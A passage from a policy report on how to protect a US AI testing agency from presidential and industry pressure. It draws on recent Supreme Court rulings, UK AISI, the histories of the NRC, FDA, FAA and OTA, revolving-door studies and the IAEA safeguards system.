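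The case's procedure partly explains the difference. A lower court had kept Cook in office with a preliminary injunction, and the government asked the Supreme Court to remove her while her lawsuit continued, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. The justices could therefore treat the governors' protection as valid without deciding every question about whether Trump had cause to fire her.

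A new AI agency would struggle to claim the same exception, because it would have no historical tradition to point to. Its supporters could ask, as Sotomayor did, why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, but she was on the losing side.

Any commission that licensed AI models would closely resemble the FTC, since it would make rules for companies and punish those that broke them. The Court formally decided only the FTC's case, but a president could very probably fire such a commission's members at will. Appointing a single director protected from removal would not help, because the Court rejected that design for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

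The law is less clear for lower-ranking officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses private verifiers. *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can directly fire an official whom a department head appointed. This may matter little in practice, because the president can fire a Commerce Secretary who refuses to fire the Under Secretary.

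### Loper Bright and deference to experts

Two years before *Slaughter*, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court reduced the weight that agencies' expertise carries in court. Under a doctrine dating from 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially when it draws on technical knowledge.

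Suppose a law covers "advanced AI systems" without saying whether the term includes a modest model attached to powerful software tools. A judge would decide, even if an AI agency had excellent technical reasons for including such a model. But if the agency found that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a network, that would be a finding of fact, which courts still review with considerable deference. The ruling therefore weakens an agency that writes rules under vague statutes much more than one that tests models and reports the results. Congress can limit this effect by defining its terms or by expressly giving the agency discretion over them.

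Under *Loper Bright*, once a court has settled what a statute means, a new president also cannot change that meaning by replacing the agency's leaders. Supporters of independence might welcome this side effect.

### What each remaining design could withstand

Congress still has several ways to limit political interference without restricting the president's power to fire an agency's head.

| Design | Settled law | Still argued |
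|---|---|---|
| Body that only evaluates and advises | It need not defer to a company's view of its own model | Whether Congress can protect its leaders from removal |
| Office serving Congress | It can investigate and report, but cannot enforce the law | How much it could demand from companies |
| Laboratory run under contract | The operator, not the president, employs the staff | How much public authority a private operator may hold |
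| Fixed funding | Congress can fund an agency without a yearly vote | Whether a president may refuse to spend the money |
| Duty to publish | Congress can set procedures that agencies must follow | Who could enforce the duty, and what a president may withhold |
| Staff protections | Statutes protect most permanent career staff | Whether all of that protection survives *Slaughter* |

A body that only evaluates and advises has the best claim to what remains of the protection from removal by the president. Common Dreams quotes the majority's statement that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be subject to such removal. A laboratory that tests models by agreement and publishes its results gives no orders, so Congress could argue that its board qualifies.

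The argument becomes much weaker if companies have to cooperate. The Court also wrote, "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." A body that could demand a model's weights and fine a developer $1 million a day for refusing, as the Hawley-Blumenthal programme could, would seem to fit that description. Congress could leave the demands and fines to the Commerce Secretary and let a protected board do only the testing. But the board would depend on a political appointee for access to models, and a Secretary who wanted to spare a company could decline to demand its model's weights.

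Even a purely advisory board might not be protected from presidential firing. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts gave courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power. The National Transportation Safety Board is closer to an advisory board, because it investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, and Trump fired one of its members in 2025.

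**An office serving Congress** would be harder for the president to control. The Government Accountability Office is the obvious host, because its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The office could test models and report its findings to legislators, but it could not license models or order a recall. It might also struggle to get models from companies, since it would have no classified knowledge of weapons to offer in exchange. Committees could subpoena the models, but this would involve the office in their partisan disputes.

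The office would still depend on politicians, and Congress abolished its last technology office. Its place in government would matter too. The Library of Congress serves legislators, but the president appoints the Librarian. In May 2025 Trump fired the Librarian and then the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library. The second dismissal came a day after the Copyright Office released a draft report on the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The timing doesn't prove that the report was the reason, but it suggests that the president should not appoint the head of an AI office.

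The proposed National AI Laboratory would be **run under contract**. Universities, non-profit groups and companies already operate dozens of federally funded research and development centers. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories have a similar arrangement. Federal rules require these centers to work objectively and avoid conflicts of interest, and allow them more access to sensitive government and private data than ordinary contractors get. The centers can also pay more than the civil service.

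*Slaughter* does not directly threaten such a laboratory, because the laboratory's scientists are not federal officers. If Burns had worked for one, the White House could not simply have dismissed him. But these contracts often give the sponsoring department a say over senior appointments. The department also decides what work to fund and whether to renew the contract, which can last up to five years. A president could therefore still pressure the laboratory through the department. Congress could reduce this danger by naming the laboratory in statute, requiring several departments to sponsor it jointly and letting it publish without their approval. The contract would also have to guard against capture by industry, since many universities able to run an AI laboratory take money from AI companies.

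**Fixed funding** protects an agency from a yearly fight over its budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But the president can choose leaders who don't want to spend the money, and Congress can lower the limit. In February 2025 the Bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, said it would not take its next payment because it already had enough. That summer Congress lowered the limit by almost half.

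**A duty to publish** comes closest to preventing what happened at CAISI in June, and it doesn't depend on who runs the agency. The law could require the center to test every model above a threshold and publish a report within, say, 60 days, with redactions only for stated reasons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Under such a law, an order to stop publishing would have been unlawful, though someone would have had to sue the government to enforce it. Congress could make that easier by letting the public sue over late reports, much as people can sue for documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

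A president could get around a badly written duty to publish test reports by classifying the reports or ending the tests. A public register would make both tactics more visible. It could list each model's name, the date of its test and whether the center had published the result, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. If the register showed that the center had withheld every report on one company and none on its rivals, outsiders could at least ask why.

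**Staff protections** could help testers resist an order to change a result. *A President Unbound* notes that *Slaughter* left open whether civil service protections are constitutional. Even if they are, they often cover technologists on short appointments less fully, and AI testing bodies rely heavily on those technologists. A tester who plans to leave in two years might benefit more from a right to attach a signed dissent to a published report.

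The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Such rules suit an agency whose actions people fear. The greater danger with an AI evaluator is that it publishes nothing, which a president could cause by firing enough members to stop it from acting. A better rule would be to publish its reports automatically unless a supermajority voted to delay them.

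Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a legal basis, which would make it harder to abolish, as Transformer says. Transformer also thinks this would protect CAISI from political influence, but legal status alone would not have saved Burns's job or kept the testing agreements on the website. The reports would have kept coming only if the law required them. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some legislators have considered moving it to another department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. A move might free CAISI from one bias, but its new head would still answer to the president.

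### Why Britain's institute has fared better

UK AISI has even less formal independence than many of these designs would give an American body. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, no Act of Parliament guarantees its existence or its right to publish, and ministers can change its work. They did so in February 2025, when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

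It does benefit from the general rules of the British civil service. A 2010 Act requires departments to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, and to have a code that commits officials to objectivity and impartiality. By convention, ministers do not sack individual officials for political reasons. A British minister who wanted to remove an official as Burns was removed would face more resistance, although the prime minister has wide legal powers over the management of the civil service.

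The institute has probably been protected mainly by political support, because ministers of both main parties have wanted Britain to have a leading testing body and have found the institute useful. That support could disappear if its findings embarrassed a government or threatened a large investment by a developer. Its record so far shows that a testing body inside a ministry can publish awkward findings about companies, but provides much less evidence of how ministers would react to awkward findings about themselves.

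Parliament has a simpler remedy than Congress, because no British equivalent of *Slaughter* prevents it from restricting ministers' power to dismiss officials. It has done this for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. An Act of 2011 requires the office to publish forecasts at least twice a year, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office has no power over the budget, just as UK AISI has none over AI models. A similar Act could require the institute to publish and give its directors some protection from dismissal, while keeping its advisory role and government funding. Ministers could later have the Act repealed, but only by winning a public vote in Parliament.

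## What nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show about capture

Legal protection from ministers or presidents does not protect an agency from industry pressure. Nuclear, drug and aviation regulators have faced that pressure for decades, and like an AI agency, they have to judge products that the makers understand best. All of them rely on industry for facts, and some also rely on it for money, though the arrangements differ. Inquiries have documented their failures in unusual detail.

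### Separating the regulator from the promoter

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear weapons, promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated the safety of its plants. According to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, the old commission gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. An official who tightened a reactor standard also raised the cost of a technology that colleagues were promoting.

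During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and where plants could be built were too weak. By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They had good reason, because a promoter's assurance that reactors are safe persuades few people. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the commission, and the NRC opened the following January. The other half became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025) in *Atomic Fission*.

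CAISI's place in the Commerce Department raises the same worry. So does the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have the Energy Department run its tests. That department descends from the promotional half of the old commission and now promotes AI in scientific research.

The NRC (2014) credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The split removed one conflict of interest, but the new agency still had to decide how much money a safety concern should cost a company. ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, excerpted by the journalists' association SEJ, describes the best-known case. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down, but senior officials held off. When workers examined the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid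 had eaten a football-sized hole into its steel vessel.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had let the operator delay the inspection by about six weeks, largely out of concern for the operator's finances. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, attacked the report and said the agency had adequate technical grounds for waiting. A regulator should weigh the cost of a shutdown, so considering the owner's finances isn't proof of capture. But the agency did not lack expertise, since its own inspectors had recognised the danger and its managers had the evidence when they chose to wait.

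A clean safety record is weaker evidence of good regulation than it sounds. The nuclear industry's defenders point to its record, and Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* reports that no accident at an American plant has ever injured a member of the public, though critics still think the NRC is too close to the companies. Suppose good regulation holds the chance of a severe accident to 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and lax regulation doubles it. With 104 reactors, the chance of 20 years without a severe accident would be 81% under the good regulator and 66% under the lax one, so such a record would barely distinguish them. A record free of AI catastrophes will be similarly weak evidence that AI is well regulated.

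The NRC's recent history is a test of whether a separate mandate lasts. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the agency 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide on a licence renewal. In June he fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The NRC could therefore lose money if it takes longer because it has found something worrying.

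The NRC has also proposed cutting its yearly inspection hours by 40%, according to an internal document that CNN saw (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The cuts would not affect the inspectors stationed at each plant, usually two. One NRC employee told CNN that government inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the agency, compared the risk to that in Japan before the Fukushima meltdown, where self-inspections had missed safety problems.

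In October 2026 the NRC began letting companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The NRC says it will still review every application independently. But FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff faster than usual, and quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". With fewer experienced staff, the NRC will find it harder to spot inadequate data from departments that promote nuclear power.

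The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, defends its autonomy and argues that soaring demand for electricity requires faster decisions (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Reviews can be faster without being worse, and a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supports efficient rules. The letter also asks the NRC to justify each requirement it removes and to hand over its staff's formal objections. Those objections would help senators see whether the agency's experts agree with its managers, the issue that mattered at Davis-Besse.

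### Drug reviewers paid for by drug companies

The FDA also depends on companies for evidence, since drug makers design, run and pay for most of the trials of their own products. Its main defence is to employ scientists who analyse the results again:

1. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company generally has to give the FDA its plan for the trial.
2. When it applies to sell the drug, it submits its results, including data on individual patients.
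3. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the FDA check the company's analysis and often run their own. Inspectors visit some of the places that carried out the trials.
4. The FDA may consult a committee of outside experts but need not follow its advice.
5. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

In "Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues measured the difference this access makes. They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published about them. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's reviewers judged that 51% had. Companies or researchers had left many of the disappointing trials unpublished and presented others as successes.

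An AI agency could copy this arrangement fairly directly. The FDA's reviewers knew which trials existed and what each one had set out to measure, which the journals' referees did not, though the reviewers weren't necessarily better scientists. If a developer had to register its dangerous-capability tests in advance and hand over all the results, officials could see whether it had run ten tests and published only the four most reassuring. This wouldn't catch a developer that never ran the right test, so the agency would still need to run its own tests.

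Until 1992 taxpayers funded drug reviews, and companies complained of long delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the FDA charge drug companies in return for committing to faster reviews. Industry fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company pays for its review whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so no single decision earns the agency more money. But the law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. These negotiations give companies influence over how the agency works, even if not over its decision on a particular drug.

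The fees probably made reviews much faster. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also found that safety problems had forced a larger share of new drugs off the market since the law passed, though the size of the increase depended on the years compared.

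Economists and political scientists disagree about whether the speed was worth it. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in "The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion" (2012), found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA had disputed some of the data behind an earlier version of this finding. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in "Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA" (2008), estimated that faster access to drugs had saved as many as 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

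These results don't contradict each other, because a policy can do more good than harm on average and still produce some rushed decisions. Carpenter's evidence also suggests that the deadlines are more to blame than the source of the money. A government could charge AI developers a fee without promising them a fast answer, or set a deadline for an agency funded by taxes. The deadline in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would be riskier than the FDA's, because a developer could release its model if CAISI were late, whereas a drug stays off the market if the FDA is late.

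The FDA's experience with fees also comes from an industry with many companies, where losing one would hardly affect the agency's budget. Even with a compulsory levy, an AI agency would have only about five main payers, so any of them could put its payroll at risk by threatening to leave the country or stop training large models. A guaranteed minimum of taxpayer funding would reduce this danger.

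Good reviewers can't protect an agency from capture if its managers overrule them. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers overwhelmingly rejected the evidence for Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and the agency's own statistical reviewer had also objected. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. An investigation by two House committees later called the approval process "rife with irregularities", partly because FDA staff had worked so closely with Biogen. The public could at least read the statistician's objections, because the FDA had published them before its advisers met.

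### Aircraft certified by the manufacturer's employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depends on industry more than the FDA does, because it lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of its work. A Boeing engineer may check that part of a Boeing aircraft meets the government's standards and approve it on the FAA's behalf. Congress has long allowed this, mainly because it saves money but also because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

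The FAA used to choose and supervise these engineers individually. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, the FAA instead authorises a whole unit inside the company, and company managers run it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this could go wrong. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

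According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing had also made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, considerably more powerful during development. Key FAA staff did not know about the change or did not understand its significance, so the agency's view of the system was based on an earlier version. AI evaluators face the same problem because a developer may retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the evaluators have tested it.

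The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that the FAA was not sufficiently aware of how MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, worked, and that the office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of those employees, in which 39% of respondents reported such pressure. The report also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

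Delegation can gradually weaken a regulator. Engineers who stop doing certification work lose practice at it, and the most ambitious may leave for companies where they can still do it. The agency then becomes less able to judge which tasks are safe to delegate, so it delegates more. This can happen without any corruption. In aviation, it went largely unnoticed for years because flying was becoming safer while delegation was in wide use.

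Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the company employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them risk penalties. The law also limits the FAA's ability to delegate the review of new and safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

Licensed verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's engineers because they would not work for the developer. But the office that licenses them could become like the FAA's office at Boeing, responsible for judging work its own staff no longer know how to do. Delegation is safest for routine tasks, such as checking the strength of a standard part, and frontier model testing includes few of those so far. A government that adopts licensed verifiers could keep its skills by repeating a share of their tests and by testing every new kind of ability itself before delegating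 that testing.

### An advisory office without powers

The Office of Technology Assessment avoided most of these dangers because it approved nothing and collected no fees. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff consulted industry, universities and interest groups, then wrote reports that usually set out several options and left the choice to Congress. This made it hard for a company to gain much by influencing the office, or for either party to accuse it of serving the other.

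Some Republicans resented the Office of Technology Assessment for publishing doubts in the 1980s about President Reagan's plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. Other critics thought its reports took too long to be useful. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own budget, the office was easy to cut, and it closed in September 1995. Congress stopped funding the office without repealing the law that created it, so that law gave it little protection.

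Drug companies can't sell new drugs without the FDA's approval, so they have a strong interest in keeping it staffed, even if they resent it. Nobody needed the Office of Technology Assessment in that way, and a purely advisory AI agency would also have few people to defend its budget. It might gain defenders by doing work that others depend on, such as answering questions from courts and existing regulators or, as UK AISI does, finding flaws that developers want to fix.

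### What officials do when they hope for an industry job

Inquiries after a disaster cover only failures, so they can't show how officials usually behave. Economists have tried to find out by comparing officials who later joined the industry with those who stayed, but their results are mixed.

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied 1,023,669 patent applications. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and many examiners later join those firms for much higher pay. The office assigns applications within each technical field roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

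Examiners who later left for a law firm granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that hired them than to other firms, or roughly eight to 12 extra patents per 100 applications. The lower estimate adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate.

Three of Tabakovic and Wollmann's findings count against the explanation that examiners simply admired good firms and later applied to them. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, where they might also have looked for work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

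Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, seem to have behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. Those who did had won more money than their colleagues in cases involving damages, and they were no softer on the study's other measures.

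The lawyers who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been the toughest. Lawyers whose future firm ranked at the 75th percentile for this specialisation had obtained 28% more in damages than those whose future firm was average. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to have led to criminal proceedings, and they were 7.4% more likely to have charged the company's chief executive. But on some measures, lawyers based in Washington were softer if they later joined such specialists, and so were lawyers who joined specialists already full of former SEC staff.

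This study examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who tried to please the industry by not pursuing a case at all. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, and said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court.

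Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial companies that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the appointment, the company-specific part of a company's share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, and its debt fell relative to its assets. Nothing similar happened when a company hired executives without regulatory experience, or former officials from an agency that did not regulate it. This suggests that many companies wanted someone who could help them manage risk. Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators had been lenient with these companies in the two years before or after the appointment, but they could see only actions the regulators had made public.

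Some more recent work again suggests that the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient. A federal law bars officials paid above a certain salary ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency on its business for a year after they leave. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found unusually many officials just below the threshold in 33 agencies. It estimated that 49% of staff in those agencies gave up pay, $6,400 on average, to stay under the threshold. The SEC was exempt until 2013. Once the rule applied there, lawyers above the threshold had worse prospects outside government, and they became more active in enforcement.

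### Why the studies disagree

The hope of a job can make an official stricter or softer, depending partly on what the employer wants and who can see the official's work. A law firm that files patents benefits when examiners are generous to it. A firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC builds a case, and winning hard cases is a good way to show that knowledge. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny, so a favour to one firm may go unnoticed. A large court judgment, by contrast, shows a lawyer's skill to the whole profession.

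The two SEC results are also compatible, because they measure different things. A lawyer could bring fewer cases than she should and still fight hard in the ones she brings. Seniority may matter too. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than those who did not, perhaps because employers can see senior officials' decisions more easily. However, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) cites research that found state insurance commissioners, who are also senior, were lenient before they left for the industry. Many of those commissioners joined the kind of company they had regulated, while the SEC's lawyers joined law firms.

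Career incentives can also lead officials to regulate more strictly than is good for the public. In *The revolving door*, Zheng proposes that officials may favour more regulation because it increases demand for people who can help companies cope with it. An AI official who hoped to join an auditing firm would have a reason to recommend more audits.

The prospect of a job at an AI developer could make a tester at a government agency better at finding fixable flaws but more reluctant to recommend a costly delay. Suppose the job would be worth $300,000 more to her than her other options. She finds a way around a model's safeguards that the developer can fix in a week. Reporting it shows her skill and raises her chance of an offer by five percentage points, which is worth $15,000 to her. Later she has evidence that the company should delay a release by six months. If reporting that lowers her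 chance by five points, it costs her $15,000. An agency that counted only the flaws its staff found would miss this reluctance.

Former employees of industry can also be lenient without hoping to return. Many accountants who review company filings at the SEC used to work for one of the four big accounting firms. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examined over 19,000 reviews. When a company's financial statements contained an error that it later had to correct, review teams with a former employee of the company's auditor were about 30% less likely to catch it. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the later published version, reports a larger gap, with these teams catching errors 16% to 19% of the time and other teams 32% of the time.

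By the later figures, these teams missed roughly half of what other teams would have caught. They are similar to the skilled AI tester in the earlier table, who drops half of their warnings but is still more useful than an unskilled tester. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful about who reviews which company, but not to refuse to hire people from industry.

Mixing staff from different backgrounds may not protect an AI agency, since having even one connected member was associated with worse results for a whole SEC team. The effect began to fade only after three to five years, and many AI testers leave government sooner than that. However, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not, so the problem may depend on the job.

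Longer bans on taking industry jobs might achieve little. Using a model based on their data, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the one-year restriction would reduce leniency by only 0.5%, partly because officials can keep their pay below the threshold that triggers it. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency, but would also reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from simulations, but they are consistent with the evidence from Gujarat, where back-checks were part of a package that made auditors far more honest.

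The SEC's history also suggests that agencies can exaggerate how much job limits would hurt recruitment. The SEC had defended its exemption by arguing that the restriction would deter skilled applicants. When it gave up the exemption in 2013, it said it no longer had undue trouble hiring, according to POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule*. An AI agency would probably have a harder time hiring, because it would compete with far higher salaries.

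The table shows how well the evidence on each design feature carries over to an AI agency. The case for in-house testing is the strongest, because the antidepressant trials show the benefit of a regulator checking company evidence itself, and the 737 MAX shows the harm of leaving too much of that work to the manufacturer.

| Design feature | Evidence from other regulators | How well it carries over to AI |
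|---|---|---|
| Separate mandate | Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission removed a plain conflict, but NRC managers still delayed the Davis-Besse inspection | Well. Departments that promote AI have the same conflict, and a split would not stop managers from overruling testers |
| Source of funds | Industry fees sped up drug reviews, and the later safety problems seem to come more from deadlines. Tax money did not save the Office of Technology Assessment | Partly. About five developers would pay most of the fees, so each would have more influence than a drug company has |
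| In-house testing | FDA reviewers with all the data saw failures that journals had missed. The FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification and misunderstood MCAS | Well for the right to see every result. Less well for the tests themselves, because AI has few agreed standards |
| Hiring limits | Patent examiners favoured future employers, but SEC lawyers bound for specialist firms were tougher. Closer checks may work better than longer bans | Partly. Testers have few possible employers in the industry, and strict limits would exclude many of the people who know the newest models |

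## What the IAEA offers as a model for AI

Each regulator described so far answers to one government. Since 2023, AI researchers, company leaders and heads of government have proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The comparison is relevant to expertise because the people who first designed international nuclear control thought inspectors would fail unless they knew as much as those they inspected.

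### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 a US government committee chaired by Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and executives from Monsanto and General Electric, which had both worked for the bomb programme. Less than two months later, the consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not keep countries from making bombs. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is commonly known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

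Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy follow much the same path. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector has to work out what the owner intends. An owner who wanted to cheat could also invent new methods, and an inspector cannot look for a device based on a principle they have never heard of. The controlling agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

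The consultants also doubted that a pure inspectorate could hire good people. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would check accounts and instruments and track where scientists were working. The job offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". UK AISI faces a similar problem today, which is partly why it offers its testers time for research.

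The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some harmless activity dangerous. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence, and the Authority's scientists would visit those reactors to do research and inspect them. The research would attract able people and keep their knowledge current. Ownership would also make cheating easier to spot, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore.

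The plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to accept it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that sharing knowledge would end the American monopoly sooner, but did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and it would not accept foreign control of its industry or the loss of its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

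The IAEA, which began work in 1957, resembles the arrangement the consultants had warned against. Countries or their companies own the nuclear plants that the agency inspects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept checks on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to offer for inspection. If an AI treaty copied those rules, the United States and China, home to the leading developers, might escape the strictest checks.

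### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards", which have nothing to do with the protections that developers build into AI models. In most countries the system works roughly like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of its facilities.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of the material, much as a warehouse does of its stock, and the state sends regular reports to the agency.
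3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find by counting, weighing and measuring radiation. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
4. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths to collect dust. A few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared.
5. The agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and approved laboratories in member states analyse the samples.
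6. The agency combines these results with satellite images and other information, draws a conclusion about the state, and reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

The accounting in steps 2 and 3 is simple in principle. Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors find only 102 kg, the other 8 kg needs an explanation.

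The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency uses these amounts to decide how precise its measurements must be. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025).

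Even plutonium is hard to measure precisely in bulk. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and can measure it only to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. The IAEA therefore relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as accounting.

The IAEA also has to decide where to inspect most closely. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff estimate how long a country would need to obtain bomb material by each possible route. They group the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and they check the shortest routes and the most sensitive materials most often. An AI agency could likewise spend most of its time on the developers closest to building a dangerous ability, but it would need good tests to identify them.

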